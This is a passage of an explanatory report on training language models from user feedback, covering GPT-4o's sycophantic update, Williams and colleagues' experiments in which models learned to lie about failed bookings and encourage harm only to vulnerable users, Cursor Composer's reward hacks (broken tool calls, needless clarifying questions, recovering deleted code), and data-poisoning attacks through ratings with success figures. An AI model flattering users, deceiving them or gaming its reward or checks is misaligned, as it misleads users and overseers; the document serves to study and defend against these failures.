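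Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a harsher account in the New York Times, describing how OpenAI had adjusted ChatGPT in a way that destabilized some users' minds. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version of the update labeled HH internally won the A/B tests because people came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway for the sake of engagement.

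The two accounts agree that people who tried the model by hand were uneasy and that the company gave more weight to user metrics. They differ on whether anyone identified the problem before launch. If the Times is right, testers found the problem and the company overruled them.

#### Four days in shared weights

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company quickly reduced the misbehavior by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

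No attacker took part in any of this. Tay failed after people found a weakness and exploited it in public, whereas ChatGPT's users only clicked on answers they liked, and the resulting change reached people who had never clicked. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave the number of weekly users as 500 million and admitted that a single default personality can't suit all of them. Not all of them used ChatGPT during those four or five days, but anyone who used the default GPT-4o after the rollout got the same altered model.

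Rolling back the update probably did not fix the whole problem. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored dated from March and also had sycophancy issues. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date the first signs of the problem to that month, when Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy comes from ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure that often gets worse when models are trained on human preferences, and attributes this to flaws in the feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But it also mentions earlier evidence of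 sycophancy in models that had not yet had such training, a result that another researcher could not reproduce on OpenAI's models. User ratings may have strengthened an existing tendency. OpenAI is similarly cautious, saying that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift.

#### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Simon Willison, a software developer who had found OpenAI's first account thin, compared the second to a good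 postmortem of a service outage (Willison (2025)).

In the first account, the company also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback, because it had focused too much on short-term reactions. Like XiaoIce's averages over months, this does little about replies that people continue to enjoy, and a person who is losing touch with reality may be among the most satisfied users.

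### Learning which users to flatter

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published an experiment on a worse version of the same failure, in which only some users get the bad behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available Meta model with safety training, using other language models to play the users and rate its answers. In each round they collected conversations with the current version, kept those with especially good or especially bad ratings, trained on them, and repeated the process with the new version. This copies batch learning from deployment, but with simulated users.

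The experiments covered four situations. In one, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as return to drugs, and liked answers that supported it. In the third, users wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, users had strong political opinions.

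Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The booking assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error. The therapy chatbot began to encourage drug use and violence. The method only reinforces whichever of the model's random variations earn better ratings, without searching for manipulative strategies, but this was enough to override the model's safety training. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to a version with 27 billion weights.

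In those runs every user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value a hard truth. So the researchers made only some of the users "gameable," meaning that harmful behavior could get them to give a positive rating. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the others implied that they were independent. With 2% of users gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and give everyone else proper advice. It could do this because its context included the user's description. The effect occurred even when the description did not call anyone gullible, and it showed little sign of fading when an even smaller share of users was gameable.

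This makes the average a poor guide. Suppose a model gave harmful advice in nine out of ten conversations with the vulnerable 2% and never with the others. Its overall rate of harmful advice would be 1.8%, and a test set without any vulnerable users would show a rate of zero. In an A/B test, the harm would look like a small improvement, because ratings from the vulnerable group would go up while the rest stayed the same.

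Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Even models trained with only gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular cue is present. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but this one came from ordinary training on ratings.

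They tried to prevent this, with mixed results. When they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of it, the harmful behavior persisted. The models' benchmark scores improved, however, so the added examples mainly made the problem harder to see. They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training, roughly as Meta's classifier did for BlenderBot 3x. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini did not flag that as harmful.

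BlenderBot 3x improved over three rounds of training, while the models Williams and colleagues trained got worse with each round. Ju and colleagues had left open whether errors compound or correct themselves when a system trains on feedback repeatedly. The comparison suggests that the answer depends on who does the grading. Meta used user ratings as one input to a reward model that also relied on paid reviewers, while Williams and colleagues used the ratings directly. The comparison is loose, though, because Meta did not check whether a minority of users got different treatment.

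The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and they concede that the advice task was unrealistic. They argue that testing on real users would be costly and possibly unethical, and that it's enough to assume a small fraction of people rate this way, which seems modest after GPT-4o. It is still unknown how quickly a large commercial model would learn the distinction when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are one signal among many.

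The review *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a later experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised real participants while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. The researchers had given the model that objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether ratings would teach it one, but it does suggest that the victims' ratings wouldn't reveal the manipulation. The same review cites a study by Akbulut and colleagues with 10,101 participants, which found that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds, so the counts of harmful answers in the simulations can't be read as counts of people harmed.

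### Between collection and release

The gap let Meta's researchers find mistakes before users encountered them. After a round of training the large model, they examined its errors, saw that the reward model was accepting replies with repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and added rules against both before continuing. They also found that training the 3-billion-weight model on ratings had not made it safer. With online learning, users would have been talking to that model while the team discovered this.

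But however long a developer waits before a release, it can't collect ratings from users who haven't arrived yet. Conversations with BlenderBot 3 were much friendlier when Meta advertised it on a small scale before launch than after the press coverage, when people came to argue about politics and Meta itself. The mix of users changed within days of the launch, and it could change as easily between the months when a developer collects ratings and the day it releases the model trained on them.

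During the gap, OpenAI got a warning from people who had talked to the model. It also still had the old checkpoint, so it could reverse the update in about a day. Its tests missed a fault that users liked, and checking each change separately couldn't show their combined effect. OpenAI has since published research on catching such faults earlier by simulating a model's deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* acknowledges that the usual evaluation suites may be too narrow to cover the uses that provoke misbehavior in a new model.

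To catch behavior aimed at a few users, Williams and colleagues recommend reading flagged answers from the training conversations, since those conversations contain the cues that trigger it. Only the developer has the conversations, so outside testers can't do this check. Reading the answers also takes time, and a company such as Cursor, which ships new weights for its coding model every few hours, has little of it between checkpoints.

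## Cursor's Composer: new weights every few hours

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and Composer is the company's own model for it. A programmer types a request, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, using tool calls, which are structured messages that the editor's software carries out. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains the model on its customers' live sessions with reinforcement learning (RL), or training on a reward signal, and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. This is still batch learning from deployment, but it is much faster than at Meta, which took months to turn a conversation into a new model.

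### The first version, on autocomplete

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model runs at every keystroke or cursor movement and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, and in those cases it is best to suggest nothing.

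Cursor wanted the model itself to hold back in those cases, so it designed a reward to teach this. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, so training makes the model show it, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model learns to hold it back. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

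The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. At Tab's request volume, something that happens once in 100,000 requests happens about 330 times in two hours, so even rare events turn up in every batch.

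### The five-hour cycle

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulation. It sets up a copy of a software project, gives the model a task, and scores the result. Jackson and colleagues consider this a good imitation of the programmer's computer and a poor imitation of the programmer, who directs the work and reacts to it. Live sessions include the real person, so Cursor uses them as a further stage of training:

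1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, a setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond to Composer's work.
3. Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from these sessions into reward signals.
4. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
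5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If there are no significant regressions, it deploys the checkpoint.

The new weights are easy to copy to data centers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 1.04 trillion weights, but the differences after one training step compress to a few gigabytes, so Cursor sends only those. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training uses the same delivery system.

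He also explained that Cursor can't rely on live training alone because people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Composer has to learn reasoning and tool use in simulation before live training can improve it.

### Fresh data and large batches

Cursor wants each round of training to use data from the checkpoint it is about to change, which researchers call on-policy data. The training rule makes a model's own answers more or less probable, so it needs answers the current model would give. Suppose Composer writes overlong comments in 30% of sessions, users complain, and one update lowers the rate to 10%, which users are happy with. A second update on the same sessions would train on the old complaints again and push the rate below what users want, toward code with no comments at all. Jackson and colleagues warn of this kind of over-optimization.

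Fresh training data can come only from customers using the new checkpoint, so releasing it to them is part of its training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, the company that helps Cursor run its models, said on the same podcast that this effectively means running A/B tests on users. Cassano said the process also leaves processors idle for long stretches, because training has to wait for sessions from the new checkpoint.

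Live feedback is also noisy. In simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a live request gets a single attempt. If the programmer throws the result away, Composer may have done badly, the task may have been impossible, or the programmer may have changed their mind.

Averaging over many sessions reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose users keep 50% of the edits from one version of the model and 51% from a better version. With 1,000 sessions for each, the typical chance error in the comparison is about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the real difference. With 100,000 sessions for each, it is about 0.2 points.

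Large batches limit any one customer's effect on the model, since a troll's sessions are a tiny part of billions of tokens. But averaging only cancels random errors. A flaw in the reward pushes the model in the same direction in every session it affects, so the model learns the flaw more reliably from a larger batch.

### What Cursor measured

Jackson and colleagues reported results from A/B tests on Composer 1.5, an earlier version. Composer's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, an edit persistence rate of 70%, for example, would have risen to about 71.6%.

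These figures come from Cursor, which has not published how many people took part, how long the tests ran, how large the margins of error were, or how it decides whether an edit persisted or a follow-up shows dissatisfaction. The gains are plausible for a method that trains on users' reactions, but the tests measured roughly what the method trains for. OpenAI's A/B tests of its GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

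### Broken tool calls

Composer sometimes makes invalid tool calls, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor at first left these examples out of training. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because an invalid call could never bring a negative reward.

Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure −1, and a broken call 0. On a task that Composer gets right one time in five, a real attempt averages −0.6, so a broken call scores higher. On a task it gets right four times in five, a real attempt averages 0.6, so a broken call scores lower. The loophole therefore increases Composer's reward only on hard tasks, which is where Cursor found it.

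Training could strengthen broken calls even though Cursor had removed them from the data, because the probabilities of all possible responses to a request have to add up to 1. On hard tasks, training kept making real attempts less probable, and some of the probability they lost would have gone to broken calls. This is an inference from how such training works, since Cursor hasn't published the details. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but this process would produce the behavior without any plan.

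Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If the penalty for a broken call is 1, a real attempt never has a lower expected reward. If the penalty is only 0.3, a broken call still has a higher expected reward on any task where Composer has less than a 35% chance of success. Cursor has not said what penalty it chose or how it discovered the hack.

Users could hardly have corrected this misbehavior through the reward signal, because Cursor discarded examples with broken calls, which would have removed any annoyed reactions from programmers too.

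### Questions in place of edits

In a second, subtler hack, Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, so it couldn't lose reward over code it hadn't written.

Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but a suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance earns more than zero on average, so training favors making it. Composer's reward had no such threshold. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that they don't describe. A rule that gave −1 for a rejected edit and 0 for an accepted one would have this effect. An edit with a 95% chance of acceptance would earn −0.05 on average and a question would earn 0, so training would favor questions even on easy requests.

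Cursor wants Composer to clarify ambiguous prompts and avoid over-eager editing, and it tests Composer 2 on both. A single session would not look like a failure, because each clarifying question seems careful on its own. The problem appeared in the overall rate of editing, which Cursor was monitoring and which would have fallen steeply without intervention. The team modified the reward function to stabilize the rate, but did not say what it changed.

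The hack might even have improved the A/B results. If an agent edits only when success is likely, more of its edits will persist. A programmer answering the agent's question isn't sending a dissatisfied follow-up, and the agent can usually write a question faster than an edit. Nothing suggests that the hack caused Cursor's gains, and Jackson and colleagues don't say which came first. The three published measures couldn't rule it out, but the editing rate in each test group could, and Cursor left that rate out of the results.

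Both behaviors were in the shared weights while customers used them, since Composer learned them from customers' sessions. Composer could have asked needless questions even of programmers who had never rejected an edit, because other users had rejected theirs. Cursor hasn't published how many checkpoints contained either behavior or how many people used them. It describes changing the reward and doesn't mention a rollback, so later training presumably removed the behaviors gradually. Short training cycles help because a corrected reward can start to change what users see on the same day.

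### Whether live users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. The risk is bigger because the model can exploit any part of the system, from how Cursor collects data to how it calculates rewards. But while cheating in simulation just earns the model a higher score, real users trying to finish their work will object, so each attempted hack serves as a kind of bug report.

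Programming is a good field for this argument. BlenderBot's users could tap a thumbs-up without thinking, but programmers have to use the code they keep, and code that doesn't run annoys them. Compilers and tests also give programmers evidence of quality that a chatbot's users rarely have.

Yet neither of Cursor's two examples clearly fits the argument. Cursor caught the questions through monitoring, and users' reactions to broken calls never entered the training data. Cursor has also caught hacks in simulation. According to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, automated monitoring agents found a later model recovering deleted code from a leftover cache file in one training task, and in another decompiling a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. During the simulated training of Composer 2, engineers noticed the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and they could add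 a reward to discourage such habits before release.

Whether a user catches a failure depends on what they can see, and how soon. Composer typically gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The following cases are hypothetical:

| What Composer does | What the programmer probably does within the hour | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code that doesn't run | Discards it or complains | Less of it |
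| Asks needless questions | Answers them, and perhaps gets irritated later | Little at first |
| Weakens a failing test so that it passes | Keeps the edit, unless they read the test | More of it |
| Hides an error message without fixing its cause | Keeps the edit, because the program seems to work | More of it |
| Leaves a security hole | Keeps the edit | More of it |

Users are likely to punish the first failure and may unknowingly reward the last three. A security hole that an attacker finds six months later can't affect a reward Cursor calculated on the day of the edit. Code staying in the codebase is weak evidence too, since it can survive because nobody has looked at it.

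Jackson and colleagues argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Both hacks arose because the reward did not. Even a perfect measure of what a programmer wants within an hour would miss harm to other people, such as the customers whose data leaks through the hole.

Training on long sessions can also reinforce rare failures. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor applied a session's final reward to everything the model had produced in it, including the summaries it writes to carry its work forward. If Composer does one harmful thing during a successful session, training reinforces that action along with the useful work around it. Cursor acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that one mistaken tool call among hundreds has a minimal effect on the final reward.

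For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise correction. It inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong and measures how the hint changes the probabilities of the next response. It then trains the model, without the hint, toward those improved probabilities for that turn only. This should work well for mistakes Cursor already knows how to spot, but someone has to notice a rare failure before anyone can write a hint for it.

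The tests before each release also have limits. Cassano said that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it, and CursorBench runs in simulated environments. Gradual change is hard to catch if each checkpoint only has to match the one before. At full pace, Cursor could release about 33 checkpoints a week, and if each edited half a percent less often than the last, the editing rate would be about 15% lower by the end of the week. Cursor hasn't said whether it also compares new checkpoints with a fixed older one.

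### Composer 2 and its successors

A few weeks after Composer 2 came out, Cassano confirmed that Cursor was still doing live training. He described the reward only as signals that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's output, and declined to say more. He said Cursor was shortening the five-hour cycle while the team worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it again as Composer took on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents working in the background for hours will get feedback less often, but that the feedback will be on a finished result, which is easier to judge than a single edit.

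Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. A failure learned from one company's programmers would then be less likely to reach everyone else. But each version would learn from fewer users, so each person's habits or malice would influence it more.

Published accounts of the later models give little information about live training. Cursor's May announcement of Composer 2.5 covers simulated tasks and the text hints but not real-time RL. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, lists the model's additional training data as undisclosed. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, as Engadget reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. By then the two companies had released a joint model, Grok 4.5.

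Customers' sessions can also reach shared weights through Grok 4.5. Cursor says the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data that capture real interactions between developers and agents. Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* adds that the companies used Composer 2.5 in developing it. A habit that Composer picked up from live users could pass to a successor in either way, even after Cursor had retired the checkpoint that learned it, though nobody has shown that this happened.

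The Cursor editor became Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes the newest model as built from a larger base model with a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. It doesn't mention live updates, so it is unclear whether the five-hour update cycle continues.

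## One user's ratings changing the model for everyone

Batches as large as Cursor's seem to keep one hostile user from changing what everyone else gets. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Choshen and colleagues at MIT and IBM found that one user who can only write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down can shift a small model's answers to questions that anyone might ask. The shift was large on multiple-choice questions, but when the model answered in its own words, most of the planted falsehoods rarely appeared.

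### What the attacker can do

The attacker in the study is an ordinary customer working alone, with no access to the developer's systems, who chooses what to ask and how to rate the reply. From time to time, the developer trains the model on the pooled ratings of all its users. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which means supplying training data chosen to change a model in the way the attacker wants. The model writes every reply, whereas most earlier studies of poisoned ratings also let the attacker write replies, as a corrupt contractor might. Tay's trolls also had more control than this attacker, because they acted as a crowd and made the bot post their own words.

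Hilel and colleagues list two reasons, besides the pooling of many people's ratings, why developers have considered such ratings safe. Training on ratings seemed to change a model's tone, style and refusals but not its factual knowledge. And users can rate only what the model has already written, which should stop them from teaching it anything new.

### Answers the model gives only sometimes

The restriction to the model's own replies is weaker than it looks, because a model picks its replies partly at random and the wording of a conversation changes the odds. Suppose the model answers a question with a false statement with probability p, and with a true one the rest of the time. A user gives the false statement a thumbs-up, worth 1, and the true one a thumbs-down, worth 0. Under the simple training rule from the refund example, the average push toward the false statement is proportional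 to:

p × (1 − p)

The factor p is there because the user can rate the false statement only when the model produces it. The factor 1 − p is there because a statement the model almost always makes can't become much more probable. The push is 0.25 when p is one half, about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, and zero when the model always or never makes the statement.

The online shop's assistant invents its refund rule once in 100,000 conversations, so ordinary customers' ratings give an average push of about 0.00001. The push is 25,000 times as strong in a conversation where the assistant has a 50% chance of inventing the rule. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a rare failure, because a prompt can make it common in the attacker's own conversations.

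The change can harm other users because the same weights answer everybody's questions. Hilel and colleagues found that part of it carried over from the attacker's wording to plain questions on the same subject.

### How the researchers tested it

They trained Zephyr-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, and also checked the attack on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of similar size. Their basic training set had 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and represented feedback from honest users.

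For most experiments they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that learns from single ratings. For each rated reply, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply is now than it was in the original model. It then adjusts the weights to make this number as small as possible:

1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. z measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have drifted overall from those of the original model, and β sets the balance between following the ratings and staying close to the original model. Training on this formula makes liked replies more probable and disliked ones less probable. The researchers repeated some experiments with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies in which one is preferred.

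They planted invented facts about two animals that don't exist, Wag and Drizzle, and four false financial headlines, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day. They also planted insecure code that connected to a financial service without checking the server's identity, which would let a criminal pose as the service and intercept the data.

In the multiple-choice test, the model saw a true and a false statement, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the false one the higher probability. For open questions, GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 1, one for repeating the planted claim (weighted 0.7) and one for subtler influence (weighted 0.3). An answer counted as poisoned if the weighted total was at least 0.4, so subtler influence alone, which adds at most 0.3, was never enough.

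### Direct access and ordinary access

To test the most that training on ratings could do, the researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, including the ability to write the replies. The trained model then picked the invented facts in 97% of the multiple-choice questions and stated them in 93% of its open answers. An ordinary user wouldn't have this access, but the result is strong evidence that ratings can change more than style.

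The results with ordinary access were weaker. The researchers tried two versions of the attack for the invented facts.

| Planted content | Attacker's access | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Direct | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| Invented facts | Ordinary | 5% | 51% or 65% | Mostly failed |
| False financial news | Ordinary | 34% | 80.7% | Mostly failed |
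| Insecure code | Ordinary | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so at 51% the model had gone from nearly always rejecting the invented animals to having no consistent answer. The figure for false headlines was already high at the start because, as Hilel and colleagues explain, a model this small tends to make things up anyway.

On open questions about the invented facts and the false news, the planted content appeared in only 16% of answers, even when the researchers used 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned. Insecure code was the exception, probably because the model had already learned that shortcut from its original training data and the ratings only had to make it more common. But the multiple-choice result for code used 2,000 hostile ratings (40% of 5,000 examples), not the few hundred that the researchers say are enough.

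DPO was much harder to exploit, with success rates of 11% or lower. The abstract of the revised *LLM Hypnosis*, listed with a new subtitle on the ICLR 2026 site, claims that the effects persist under both methods, which is a generous description of the DPO results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similarly weak effect when an attacker supplies 10% of the DPO training pairs. The models learned to rank the planted reply above the alternative in nearly all of these pairs, but they only sometimes wrote such replies to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO trains the relative probability of two replies. If the planted reply has a probability of 0.1% and the alternative 10%, training can reverse the ranking by cutting the alternative to 0.01%, and users will still almost never see the planted reply.

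The attack had little effect on the model's performance on a general test. On TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many school and university subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the direct-access training and 62.9% after it. Scores also stayed around 60% in the experiments with ordinary access.

### Whether honest users drown out hostile ones

One customer could hardly supply 10% of a popular product's ratings, which would be 100,000 if the developer collected a million. The danger therefore depends on whether an attack requires a certain share of the data or only a certain number of examples.

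Hilel and colleagues tested this with the false headlines, training 240 models for each combination of hostile and honest ratings. With 2,000 honest ratings, adding 1,000 hostile ones raised the attack's success rate from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 honest ratings, adding 1,000 hostile ones raised it from 32% to 73%. The hostile share of ratings was 33% in the first case and 9% in the second, but the increase in the second was still about 70% as large.

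Larger experiments on a different kind of attack suggest the same thing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors planted during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text gathered mostly from the web. The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The researchers trained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

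Souly and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that turns a model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present, while the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to the results is:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

n is the total number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data as well, but in their experiments a hundredfold increase in clean data barely helped.

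Honest ratings on other topics don't counteract an attacker's false claim, however many there are. Ratings of recipes and spreadsheets, for example, contain no information about whether Wag is an animal. Only users who receive the false answer, recognize that it's false and rate it down can counteract the attack. Few users see the answer before the attack succeeds, and in the case of the shop's refund rule, most of those who see it are pleased with it.

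Some newer results show more benefit from clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers taught models to answer in German when the user was called Michael. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behavior appeared no matter how much clean data they added, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, it weakened once there was enough clean data that a batch of 128 examples contained, on average, less than one poisoned example. With 400 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, it disappeared. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most, but adding clean data helped when that number was close to the minimum needed to teach the behavior.

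Making a model take harmful actions may also require more poison than making it produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the backdoor trigger worked on 20% of prompts at the end of training when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, but on at most 1.4% when it made up 0.01% or less. Since a smaller share also meant fewer poisoned documents, this doesn't show that the share itself matters.

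### The distance from a real product

In Souly and colleagues' study, the attackers wrote the text that the models learned to imitate. Someone who can only rate replies has much less control. The backdoors also depended on a trigger that never appeared in honest data, so nothing in that data contradicted them. By contrast, a model's training data includes a great deal of text about Apple, which can contradict a false headline about the company. The two studies together don't show that 250 bad ratings could corrupt ChatGPT.

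The ratings experiments also differ from real products in ways that favor the attacker. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers stopped at 10,000 honest ratings. No real users took part, and Zephyr had already learned from UltraFeedback, the source of the honest ratings, so it had little left to learn from them. In a real product, new honest ratings might do more to counteract the hostile ones, especially on popular subjects. The researchers didn't filter the data, and they acknowledge that commercial developers may already have filters that would stop the attack. Nobody has publicly shown the attack working on a deployed product.

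Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the number stays constant for larger models or for more harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training. The LLM Hypnosis result for code suggests that hostile ratings can cause some harmful behavior in a small model, though it took 2,000 of them.

### Proposed defenses

Hilel and colleagues recommend caution when training on unfiltered ratings, and they contacted major providers to support work on protections. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering the data before training, testing the finished model for hidden behavior, and continuing training on clean data, which weakened the backdoors in their experiments.

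Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must choose their data first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty has been getting their text into a training set. A feedback button largely removes that difficulty because it is there to collect training data, but it also gives developers a record of who rated what. Hundreds of ratings from one account on the same odd subject should stand out, and capping ratings per account would force an attacker to open many accounts. The filters that Meta's researchers tested against trolls might catch someone who keeps approving bizarre claims, but plausible false news would be harder to catch.

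Another approach is to make training tolerate some false ratings. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists several studies of training on noisy or partly corrupted preferences, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses the problem for DPO. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, an earlier version of the study by Williams and colleagues, suggests letting outside annotators veto users' ratings. This would work better against false facts than it did against manipulation, because an annotator can look up whether an animal exists.

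Developers can also train in smaller steps. When Souly and colleagues cut the step size for GPT-3.5-Turbo to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90. But smaller steps also slow down what the model learns from honest users.

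## Writing one user's conversations into weights

An ordinary customer's opinions hardly move a model trained on a pool of 100,000 ratings, but when an assistant trains for one person, that person's everyday remarks can fill a whole batch of training data. Research systems published in 2026 train this way without rating buttons, using whatever the user types next as the training signal.

### Training between replies

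OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer, where it can read files and run commands. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, connected it to a server that hosts the model and trains it while the person works. The cycle runs as follows:

1. OpenClaw sends the conversation to the server, and the model writes a reply or calls a tool.
2. The server receives whatever comes next, which is either the user's next message or the tool's output.
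3. A second model, the judge, reads the reply together with what followed it and scores the reply +1, −1 or 0. The judge can vote several times, in which case the majority decides.
4. If what followed contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. "You should have checked the file first" might become an instruction to read a file before editing it.
5. After collecting 16 samples, the server trains the model on them and loads the new weights, while the model keeps answering.

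This is online learning in the strict sense, and the cycle includes no test of the new weights before they produce the next reply.

The judge follows written rules. A reply gets +1 if the user says thanks or simply moves on, or if a tool runs without an error. It gets −1 if the user asks for a change or rephrases the request, or if the tool reports a failure caused by the assistant. Unclear cases get 0.

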